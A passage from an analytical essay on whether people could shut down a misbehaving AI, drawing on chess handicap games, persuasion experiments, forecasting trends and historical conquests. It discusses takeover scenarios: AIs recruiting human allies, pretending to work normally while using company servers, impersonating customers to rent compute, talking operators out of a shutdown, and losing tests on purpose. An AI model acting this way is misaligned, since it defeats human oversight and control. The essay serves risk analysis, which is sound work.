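People may accept all these differences and still imagine a human opponent. The classic evidence comes from research on religion. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) told 18 university students to assume that God exists and asked them about God. All but one agreed that God can perform several mental activities at once, and all but one agreed that God knows everything.

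The students also listened to short stories. In one, a boy gets his leg trapped in a river and prays. God is answering a prayer in another part of the world, but soon pushes a rock aside so that the boy can escape. After each story, the students heard a list of statements and said whether each had been in the story. One was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't mention God finishing anything, and a God who can do many things at once wouldn't need to finish answering one prayer before turning to the next. On statements like this, which implied that God has human limits, the students answered correctly 39% of the time, compared with 86% for ordinary facts about the plot.

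Barrett and Keil then asked 13 other people to retell four of the stories in writing, with the originals in front of them. Twelve gave God human limits in at least one retelling, and half of all the retellings included such limits. In one story, a jet lands while God is listening to birdsong. One person wrote, "The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds." Barrett and Keil hadn't asked these people about their beliefs, so the retellings alone don't show that anyone contradicted themselves.

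Another version of the experiment is closer to AI. Fifteen students heard a description of Uncomp, a computer in the year 4093 made of microscopic disks that cover the whole Earth. It reads minds, has no central processor and does many things in many places at once. In a quiz on the description, fourteen students got full marks and the other made one mistake. The students then heard the same stories with Uncomp in God's place. They answered correctly on 49% of the statements that gave Uncomp human limits and 82% of those about ordinary facts. Some remembered Uncomp moving, although the description said its disks don't move.

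Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, argues that the stories themselves led people to these answers. In the river story, "though" God was answering another prayer, God responded to the boy "before long". That wording makes sense only if the other prayer might have delayed God's response to the boy, so a competent reader will infer that God deals with prayers one at a time. Westh suggests repeating the experiment without such cues.

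He also points to a version in which the errors almost disappeared. Participants read about three imaginary beings with God's powers and could look back at the descriptions while they answered. Their score on statements about limits, scaled by their accuracy on ordinary facts, was 92%, compared with 62% for people who read the same stories about God. Another group received only a general instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human", and they did no better than people given no advice.

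The wording of stories probably can't explain everything. The Psychonomic Society's *God is human-like* describes a 2018 study by Barlev and colleagues in which people were slower to judge statements about God when their intuitions about people conflicted with what they had learned about God. This was true even of people who had been Christians for more than 80 years. Heiphetz et al. (2015) suggest that people may start from a human mind and adjust too little. If so, people might picture an AI as only somewhat faster than a person even when told it runs a thousand times faster.

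Research suggests that people may also attribute human traits to AI. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* that describing an AI as sentient also made people think of it as more autonomous. People who attribute one human quality to an AI seem to infer others, so they could expect resentment, ambition or limits that a particular AI doesn't have. These errors could make them too frightened of it or not frightened enough.

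These experiments show that people can describe a mind's unusual powers correctly and then fail to use the description. Someone who knows that an AI has a million copies may still be thinking of one machine and one switch when they agree with Example 1. However, none of the experiments asked people to predict who would win a contest, and Uncomp was fictional.

### Expecting to lose without foreseeing how

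People sometimes defend Example 1 by challenging others to explain exactly how an AI would win. Yudkowsky and others answer with an example from chess. An amateur who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. An amateur who could predict all of the grandmaster's moves would play just as well.

The point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI could defeat humanity. They spend a month looking for a way it could win and find none. If the AI were about as skilled as they are, they might have had an 80% chance of finding a winning plan if one existed. Their failure should then raise their confidence that people would be safe from 50% to

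0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

If the AI were far more skilled, they might have had only a 5% chance of finding the plan. The chance of missing it would then rise from 20% to 95%, and their confidence that they are safe would rise to just 51%. Failing to think of a way they could lose is therefore very weak evidence that they are safe from a far more capable opponent, although it would be strong evidence if the opponent were their equal.

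*How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives the example of hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago, who couldn't have imagined flight or cities of millions of people. Their failure to imagine these things was no evidence that they would never happen. But the changes took thousands of years, so the example doesn't show how quickly an AI could do something people hadn't imagined.

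The chess argument also needs independent reasons to think that the AI is better at the particular contest and that skill decides it. A grandmaster can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can learn to play it perfectly. Switching off a program in a single sealed container may be a similar contest. The starting position matters too, since even a strong player may lose after giving up enough pieces. People who used the argument to dismiss every search that found no danger would never count any evidence as a sign of safety.

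Karnofsky's argument relies less on unforeseen moves. He thinks AIs no cleverer than people could win through numbers and resources, and he describes ways they might do it, such as recruiting human allies or pretending to work normally while using a company's servers for their own plans. He calls these scenarios speculative and warns against relying on any particular way of stopping the AIs, including shutting down servers.

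### When people lack the concepts

Example 1 describes a "misbehaving" AI, which assumes that people would recognise misbehaviour. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer gives a reason to doubt this. He can't list options that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, and writes short memoirs from those humans' point of view.

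In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They do exactly what the ants want, but no ant could ask them to study infectious disease, so the colonies collapse when a disease strikes. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like, and they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies so that they can kill them there. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but even afterwards the humans couldn't explain to them what a farm is.

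Later memoirs describe restrictions on what the humans may do. Humans who may only give the ants information can tell them where food is, but can't explain a fungus. Those who may take only actions that ants would recognise can steer an infected ant away from the colony, but can't develop a treatment. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be the same creatures.

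His argument also applies outside contests. All these humans serve the ants in some sense, but things still go wrong because the ants lack the concepts to say what they want. An off switch wouldn't help much, since the ants wouldn't know when to use it and might switch off the humans developing the treatment while keeping the ones farming anteaters.

The analogy assumes that the gap between people and AI would resemble the gap between ants and people. Unlike ants, people can learn science, ask an AI to explain itself and use other AIs to check the explanation. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that human understanding will keep growing, but he sees no reason to be confident that people could understand everything important, even with enough time and help. He notes that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after physicists developed it.

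He also thinks that many researchers who work on controlling superhuman AI are picturing something more modest than an AI that surpasses people as far as people surpass ants. An AI might simply be faster than people, or act on a larger scale, while understanding the world less well. It might release a deadly organism even if it could neither make new scientific discoveries nor keep itself running for more than a year. People would have all the concepts they needed to deal with such an AI, and the danger would be that they reacted too slowly.

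### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that performance on some tasks has a low limit, even for a better mind, because chaos makes small uncertainties about the world grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful for a few days, but after about 10 days the simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

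Exponential growth makes extra precision a poor bargain. If the error in a forecast starts at e and doubles every d days, it reaches the largest tolerable size E after

d × log₂(E/e)

days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would therefore extend the forecast by only about ten doublings. If the error doubled every day, that would be ten more days. Heninger and Johnson think that brains may be partly chaotic as well, which would make it harder for a superhuman agent to manipulate people, since it couldn't predict how they would respond.

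Several readers replied that an agent doesn't need to predict a chaotic system to control it. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, and people cope with unpredictable weather by building things that work in any weather. In the same way, a manipulator can watch how someone responds and adjust. Another reader pointed out that this requires continuing contact, so a retreat into nature might clear the person's mind of the influence. Defenders could also base some decisions on random numbers that the AI can't guess.

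Chaos therefore rules out certain plans, such as making a minister resign next year with a single remark today. One reader imagined an AI that did the work of 10 trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. Even that AI couldn't forecast next month's weather. But a superhuman agent would still be far more capable than people, despite these limits.

Experiments also take time. Suppose a research project takes people ten years, two of which they spend waiting for results. An AI that thought 50 times as fast would get through the other eight years of work in about two months, but it would still have to wait two years for results. The project would go 4.6 times as fast, and no increase in thinking speed could make it more than five times as fast. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow an AI down.

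An AI could reduce the waiting by running experiments in parallel or designing better ones, and writing software or persuading people involves less waiting than growing cells. Still, this objection supports Example 1 more than the objection about chaos does, because a plan that needs two years of laboratory work gives people two years to discover it. But people would have to be looking for it, and they also face delays. An AI thinking at 50 times human speed could do the equivalent of 100 days of human thinking during a two-day emergency meeting about whether to switch it off.

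Intelligence alone doesn't give an agent power. The cleverest people don't run most countries, and a genius in a locked cell still needs someone to open the door. Governments, banks and companies control the money, factories and weapons that an AI would need, and they don't have to hand these over just because it reasons well.

Karnofsky replies that people would hand over a great deal to AI because doing so would be profitable. He expects businesses to use AI throughout the economy and perhaps to let it operate robots and weapons. He also asks readers to imagine a population of skilled humans, about as large as ours, living on another planet and trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. That would be frightening even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth. They could earn money by trading, pay people to act for them and rent servers in those people's names.

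Keeping AI out of most of the economy wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Karnofsky quotes Shulman's description of a world with plenty of unused computing power as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself and recruit a few people to rent more machines, and the group might look like an ordinary trading firm to everyone else.

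Many of these steps depend on institutions that people control. Karnofsky notes that customers can usually rent computing power without appearing in person, so an AI could impersonate one. Cloud companies could change that by checking who their large customers are and what they run. If they did, Example 1 would be more likely to be true, even if the AI were just as fast and clever.

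## Forecasting large gaps in ability from small ones

Nobody has seen people try to switch off a superhuman agent, but there have been many contests between opponents of unequal skill. A forecaster could measure how much a small gap in skill changes the result and extend the pattern to a larger gap, much as Pummer extended judgements about pain. Unlike Pummer, the forecaster can check the conclusion against what actually happens.

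### Handicap games in chess

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If the stronger player leads by d points, their expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player with a lead of 400 rating points has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. Each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If a master scores 0.91 against a club player, who scores 0.91 against a beginner, the formula predicts that the master will score 0.99 against the beginner, even if they have never played. The prediction assumes that skill lies on a single scale.

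If contests over control of an AI followed the same formula, a good safety record could mislead people. Suppose operators stop misbehaving AIs 99% of the time. If the AIs gained 400 points, the operators would still succeed 91% of the time. Another 400 points would lower their success rate to 50%, and 400 more would lower it to 9%. Someone who expected every gain to lower the rate by eight percentage points, as the first did, would predict 83% after the second gain instead of 50%.

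In Example 1, however, people also start with more resources, since they own the hardware and the power supply. Chess players can measure the value of such a head start by playing at odds, where the stronger side begins without one of its pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), it seemed obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat a superhuman program in a slow game.

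In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem tested that belief against a version of Leela, an open-source chess program. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. In 31 games without one of its rooks, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 0.71. By the formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points over opponents who averaged 2166, so Leela without a rook did as well as a player rated 2321 would normally do with all their pieces. Another chess program measured the accuracy of the humans' moves. Every human winner had an accuracy of at least 97%, and some people lost with 90 to 92%.

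Faster games produced more lopsided results. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Leela gave Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, an extra knight and beat him 14–2. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman says he offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed people an extra second per move, and eventually Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize, 20–14. No other grandmaster came close to an even score.

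Skill can therefore make up for a larger disadvantage than experts expected, but how much larger depends on conditions such as how long people have to think. With a rook missing, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz against members of the world's top 50, nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. The handicap was almost enough in Jerusalem, where people had hours, but far too small in blitz, where they had seconds to move. If the same is true of Example 1, people's control of the hardware would protect them much better when they had weeks to respond than when they had minutes.

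Leela also had advantages that an escaping AI might lack. Its developers had adapted it to these handicaps, and its odds versions had played over a million games by December 2025. It could see the whole board, and its opponents had to follow the rules, whereas an AI's operators can hide information from it or cut its power without warning.

### Crowds and unusual opponents

In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, played a single game against more than 143,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. LatestLY reported that Chess.com, which hosted the game, had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin, but the game ended in a draw after 32 moves. TarjeiJS writes in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on the fifth move 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and another move beat it by only 700 votes.

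The crowd of 143,000 that drew with Magnus Carlsen wasn't 143,000 times as good as one player. It cast 508,000 votes, about 16,000 a move, so only about a ninth of its members voted on a typical move. It also had five coaches, including a grandmaster, and more than 30,000 forum comments where people could point out one another's mistakes. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that, in earlier games, Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, and Carlsen drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat a Norwegian one in 2014. Four games can't show how much strength each additional person adds, but they suggest that having more people helps when they have time to discuss a move and a good way to reject bad ideas.

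Skill at Go does not lie on a single scale. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program usually won by leading KataGo to misjudge large encircled groups of stones, but it otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. A strong amateur then learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

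A high rating therefore doesn't guarantee victory over every weaker opponent. This gives defenders of Example 1 some hope, since people might find a similar weakness in a superhuman agent. But the researchers found KataGo's weakness by playing an enormous number of games against a program that didn't learn from its defeats. People would need to find the agent's weakness in advance, on a copy they could safely test, and the weakness would still have to be there when they needed to exploit it.

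### Arguing with expert persuaders

People who control a switch may still be talked out of using it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

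| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. (The last row compares them with the AI in the later experiment. A similar comparison within the first experiment puts the uncoached debaters 6.0 points behind.)

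The elite debaters beat random members of the public by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by more than that. A forecaster who assumed the best people were close to the limit of persuasion would have underestimated the AI.

However, the AI's lead came mainly from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

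Knowing what causes the lead makes it easier to judge how far it could grow. An AI that already replies in under a second gains little by replying a hundred times faster, because people can't read any faster. Operators could remove much of this advantage by limiting how much the AI may write to them. Such a limit wouldn't help against an AI that found better arguments, and the experiments don't show how persuasive such an AI would be.

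In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again months later, they could no longer detect an effect on new donations. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

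A temporary effect would be enough if an AI only had to delay a shutdown. But the participants were paid volunteers discussing policies with strangers, and the most they could donate was £1. An operator with orders to switch off a dangerous system has stronger reasons to resist persuasion than they did.

### Small conquering forces

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) challenges the idea that a group must start with more power than everyone else combined to take over. It discusses three conquerors who gained control of large territories or trade routes with small forces. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, from a history textbook, Hernán Cortés had six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon when he set out for what is now Mexico in 1519.

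Cortés's six hundred men defeated the Aztec Empire with help from native allies and smallpox. Another part of the textbook, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, describes how smallpox killed thousands in the capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521 and left its army much weaker. Kokotajlo responds to the point about disease with the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers and captured ports around the Indian Ocean without help from an epidemic. One critic replied that Afonso had mostly taken trading posts, not conquered civilisations, and that successful campaigns are common in history.

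The role of allies partly supports Kokotajlo. If an outsider can exploit existing rivalries, as Cortés did, then it is a mistake to count all of humanity on one side, as Example 1 does. However, Kokotajlo chose his cases because the conquerors succeeded, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed. Estimating a small force's chances would also require a list of failed expeditions, just as a rating system requires losses as well as wins. Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, but in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said reading more history hadn't changed his overall opinion.

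### Growth that compounds

A forecast about a future AI also depends on how quickly its abilities grow. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people the first few numbers of an exponentially growing series and asked them to predict a later one. Most answers were far too low, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. Economists have since found that many households make the same error about compound interest on savings and loans.

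The most widely discussed measure of AI progress grows in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

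When METR (2026) re-estimated its figures in January, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days over the full period since 2019. Suppose a model now has a horizon of 12 hours. After t days, the horizon will be

12 × 2^(t/D) hours

where D is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 206 hours | about 3,530 hours |
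| 196 days | 44 hours | 159 hours |

At 40 hours a week, one person would take about a month to work 159 hours and nearly two years to work 3,530. Someone with exponential growth bias might see that the horizon had recently risen from 6 to 12 hours in 89 days and expect it to rise by another 6 hours every 89 days. They would predict a horizon of 37 hours after a year, which is close to the slower forecast but less than a fifth of the faster one. Even after correcting this bias, they still wouldn't know which doubling time to use.

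The starting point is uncertain too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, quoting METR's data file, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. With the faster doubling time, that range becomes 91 to 1,040 hours after a year. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and the 206-hour forecast is about 13 times that limit.

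METR added much longer tasks in a November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. The models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI trying to escape might need both kinds of ability. It can tell at once whether it has broken into a computer, but it may wait months to learn whether it used good judgement in choosing a person to deceive.

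Equal proportional increases on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By contrast, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that different ways of handling uncertainty about how long people take changed doubling times by less than 10%, although individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

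AI time horizons are much shorter on real work than extrapolations from METR's scale suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AIs succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolations gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam argues that this is more than a delay of a few doublings, because OpenAI's real-world horizon was also growing much more slowly than forecast.

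OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes the company's progress more favourably. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The choice of success rate explains part of the contrast with Naam. Even on METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but about 70 minutes at 80%. The success rate that matters for an escape depends on whether people would notice the failed attempts.

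### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) and AI experts gave less than a 10% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

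More recently, the speed of AI research itself surprised some forecasters. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much Anthropic's models were accelerating the company's own work. It found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

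These results aren't a clean test of the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures easily checked tasks and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a person can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much.

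Forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AIs can complete software tasks by late 2026 that take people months. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that AIs can finish alone by a factor of more than 100. Yet Zvi thinks that the speed-up at Anthropic puts AI progress several months ahead of the same scenario. Both could be right, because Zvi is comparing how much AI accelerates research that people still direct, and an assistant that needs frequent help can still speed up people's work.

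An older forecast shows the danger of extending a curve too far. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Whether growth in ability will slow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) uses the population forecast as a warning about AI. The singularity hypothesis holds that AIs will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that this would require extremely fast growth over a long time. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if ability doubles every two years. He cites a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a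 thousandfold in just under 18 months.

Thorstad expects improvements in AI to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept up its rate of improvement only by spending far more money and labour. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same shortage of easy discoveries, because the shortage depends on the problem and not on who is working on it. He also argues that one slow step can hold back a whole algorithm, just as waiting for experimental results can hold back a research project.

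The time an AI takes to make a large gain in ability depends heavily on whether its progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first doubling of its ability takes a year. If every later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold increase) take about four and a half years. They take ten years if every doubling takes the same time, and about 33 years if each takes 25% longer than the last. After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases would be only about five months apart. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi makes the same general point about forecasting exponential growth, that small differences in acceleration can produce very different dates.

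The calculation also treats ability as a quantity that can double. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a temperature scale does. If so, a claim that an AI is a thousand times as intelligent as a person has no clear meaning, and both sides of the argument need to name the task they are measuring.

Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) partly answers Thorstad, though it doesn't discuss him. Davidson thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because AI labour roughly doubled the pace of progress before a shortage of computing power held it back. He also thinks some recent progress came from improvements becoming easier to find, whereas Thorstad expects them to become harder to find. But he says computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and he calls an intelligence explosion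 far from inevitable. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

Thorstad's argument works best against forecasts of growth over many orders of magnitude, where a small slowdown has time to accumulate. It does less to support Example 1. An AI could win a contest against its operators after a much smaller improvement, and Leela didn't need to be a thousand times as good as a master to beat one while playing without a rook.

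### Conditions for a sound extrapolation

A measured pattern supports a forecast about a much larger gap if the measure still means the same thing at that size, the same mechanism produces the gap throughout, the pattern has held over a wide tested range, and no known limit lies between that range and the larger gap. The best evidence for Example 1, the record of successful shutdowns, meets the first condition because a system is either running or stopped, but it fails the second because ordinary programs do nothing to prevent a shutdown.

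Forecasters can test how far a trend extrapolates by fitting it to AIs released before a certain date, using it to predict the later ones, and seeing how quickly the errors grow. If the trend goes wrong after a fourfold increase, it is poor evidence about a hundredfold one. Limits need a separate check, because a trend can fit perfectly until it reaches one. For example, people's reading speed limits an AI that persuades by writing more, and neither side in a simple game can do better than perfect play. Either limit could leave a far more capable system with little extra advantage.

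Researchers could also collect data that fits Example 1 better by having AIs of different abilities try to avoid shutdown inside a sealed test system. They could vary the defenders' skill, response time and control over the hardware. Like the chess handicaps, the results would show how much each of these protections helps, and whether it helps less as the AIs improve. A sufficiently capable AI might recognise the test and lose on purpose, so its defeats would be weaker evidence than its victories.

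## Techniques for correcting a judgement, and how well they work

To correct an intuition that seems to respond too weakly to size, people can change the order of the questions, practise judging large numbers, state a probability in a different form, or check their beliefs against one another. These techniques often change people's answers, but it is harder to show that the new answers are better. For example, a technique that made every answer ten times larger would leave people just as insensitive to size.

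### Valuing one case first

In 2013 Christopher Hsee and three colleagues proposed a technique called unit asking. Before people decide how much to give to a group, a fundraiser asks how much they would give to one member. In the first experiment, people imagined a kindergarten principal who wanted to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. People who heard about only one child offered about $15, while those who heard only about the group of 20 offered about $18. People who had first named a sum for one child offered 2.7 times as much for the 20 as people who hadn't. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, attributes the increase to people comparing the two numbers.

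Simmons repeated the experiment twice. The original effect was 0.88 standard deviations, a measure of how widely offers vary from person to person. Simmons found an effect of 0.24 with materials he had written himself, which could have been due to chance, and 0.48 with the original materials and more participants. He concluded that the effect was real. In a similar 2020 experiment with 1,039 Americans, unit asking raised the average offer from $8.25 to $15.03, although it made no difference to many participants. There was no clear difference between appeals for children, koalas and forests.

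A technique can increase donations without making donors more sensitive to the number of people helped. Suppose donors offer $18 whether there are 20 children or 200, and unit asking raises both offers to $49. The charity receives nearly three times as much, but the scope elasticity is still 0.

In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) tested whether unit asking makes people more sensitive to group size. They also tried a longer version, in which people first say what they would give to help one person, then a few people, and so on up to the whole group. In four experiments with 2,045 people, they found no evidence that offers rose with group size. Unit asking gave donations a single boost, and the longer version gave a bigger boost in three of the four experiments. In a fifth experiment, 537 people answered contingent valuation questions instead,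 and their answers responded to size whichever technique the researchers used. Sensitivity to size may therefore depend more on what people are valuing than on the questions that lead up to it.

Unit asking can also backfire. In three later experiments, 3,442 Americans imagined working for an international aid organisation and rated projects to treat an infectious disease. In the first two experiments, some participants rated a small project, usually for one person, before rating a separate project for a larger group. This often made them less motivated to help the larger group. For a project to treat 20 children, their average motivation was 76 out of 100, compared with 82 among participants who rated only the larger project. Those who rated the small project first may have felt that they had already done their part or had less money left.

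In the third experiment, unit asking raised average motivation from 82 to 87, but only when the one child belonged to the group of 20 and participants knew about the whole group from the start. That may not be essential. Johnson and Finkel found that unit asking worked in a survey about government spending to prolong American lives, even though their question about one life didn't describe that person as one of the 100 people in the next question.

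The safest way to use unit asking on Example 2 would be to explain at the start that the question is about all future generations, then ask how bad it would be to lose one of them, and finally ask how bad it would be to lose them all. If people responded as they did in the donation experiments, they would judge losing the future to be worse than they had first thought, but they might give the same answer for ten generations as for ten million. Someone who thinks that each generation matters equally would still have to multiply the badness of losing one generation by the number of generations.

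### Building up to a large number

Geology students have a similar difficulty with time, in that they can often put events in the right order but don't grasp how long the gaps between them were. Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues (2017), in *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, tested a lesson based on nested comparisons. Students made ten time lines, each a metre long and ending in the present. The first covered their own lives, the second a human lifespan of 75 years, the third 520 years of American history, and the last all 4.6 billion years of the Earth's history. On each new line, students calculated where every earlier line would begin, and the teacher corrected their mistakes. On the line for 6 million years of human evolution, for example, all of recorded history takes up less than a millimetre.

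Resnick and colleagues randomly assigned 49 students to this lesson and 58 to a longer version of the usual class on rock layers. A month later, both groups answered a question about a textbook diagram that gives the most recent 542 million years more space than the two billion years before them. Among students who had made the time lines, 48% wrongly answered that the recent period had lasted longer, compared with 69% of the others. In the time-line group, 37% answered correctly, compared with 30% in the other group. Resnick and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant, but the seven-point difference in correct answers could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

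On a second question about geological time, students who took the time-line lesson made fewer very large errors but were no more likely to choose the right answer. They were also no better at placing large numbers on a number line, perhaps because the task was too easy for both groups. A guest lecturer taught the new lesson, while the regular assistants taught the usual one, so some of the benefit could have come from the lecturer's enthusiasm.

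The 90-minute lesson was too long for most courses, so Resnick and colleagues tried an exercise that took about 30 seconds and left out the nesting. At the start of each of ten lectures, students saw the textbook diagram beside a blank time line drawn to scale. They used a clicker to guess where one of the periods belonged, and then saw the correct answer. In the semester before the exercise was introduced, 62% of students answered the question about geological time correctly, compared with 76% and 73% in the next two semesters. Students who did the exercise also placed numbers in the billions more accurately and got higher exam marks.

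A second instructor showed students the correct answer without asking them to guess first. These students were no better at placing numbers in the billions than the instructor's previous class, and their exam marks were lower. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the students hadn't worked out how the two diagrams fitted together, so the extra picture confused them. But this comparison was between different semesters, not randomly assigned groups, and a different instructor used each method, so the results suggest but don't prove that guessing before seeing the answer helps people learn.

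All these gains were in questions of fact, so they don't show that the students would care more about a larger number of lives.

### Stating a probability in different ways

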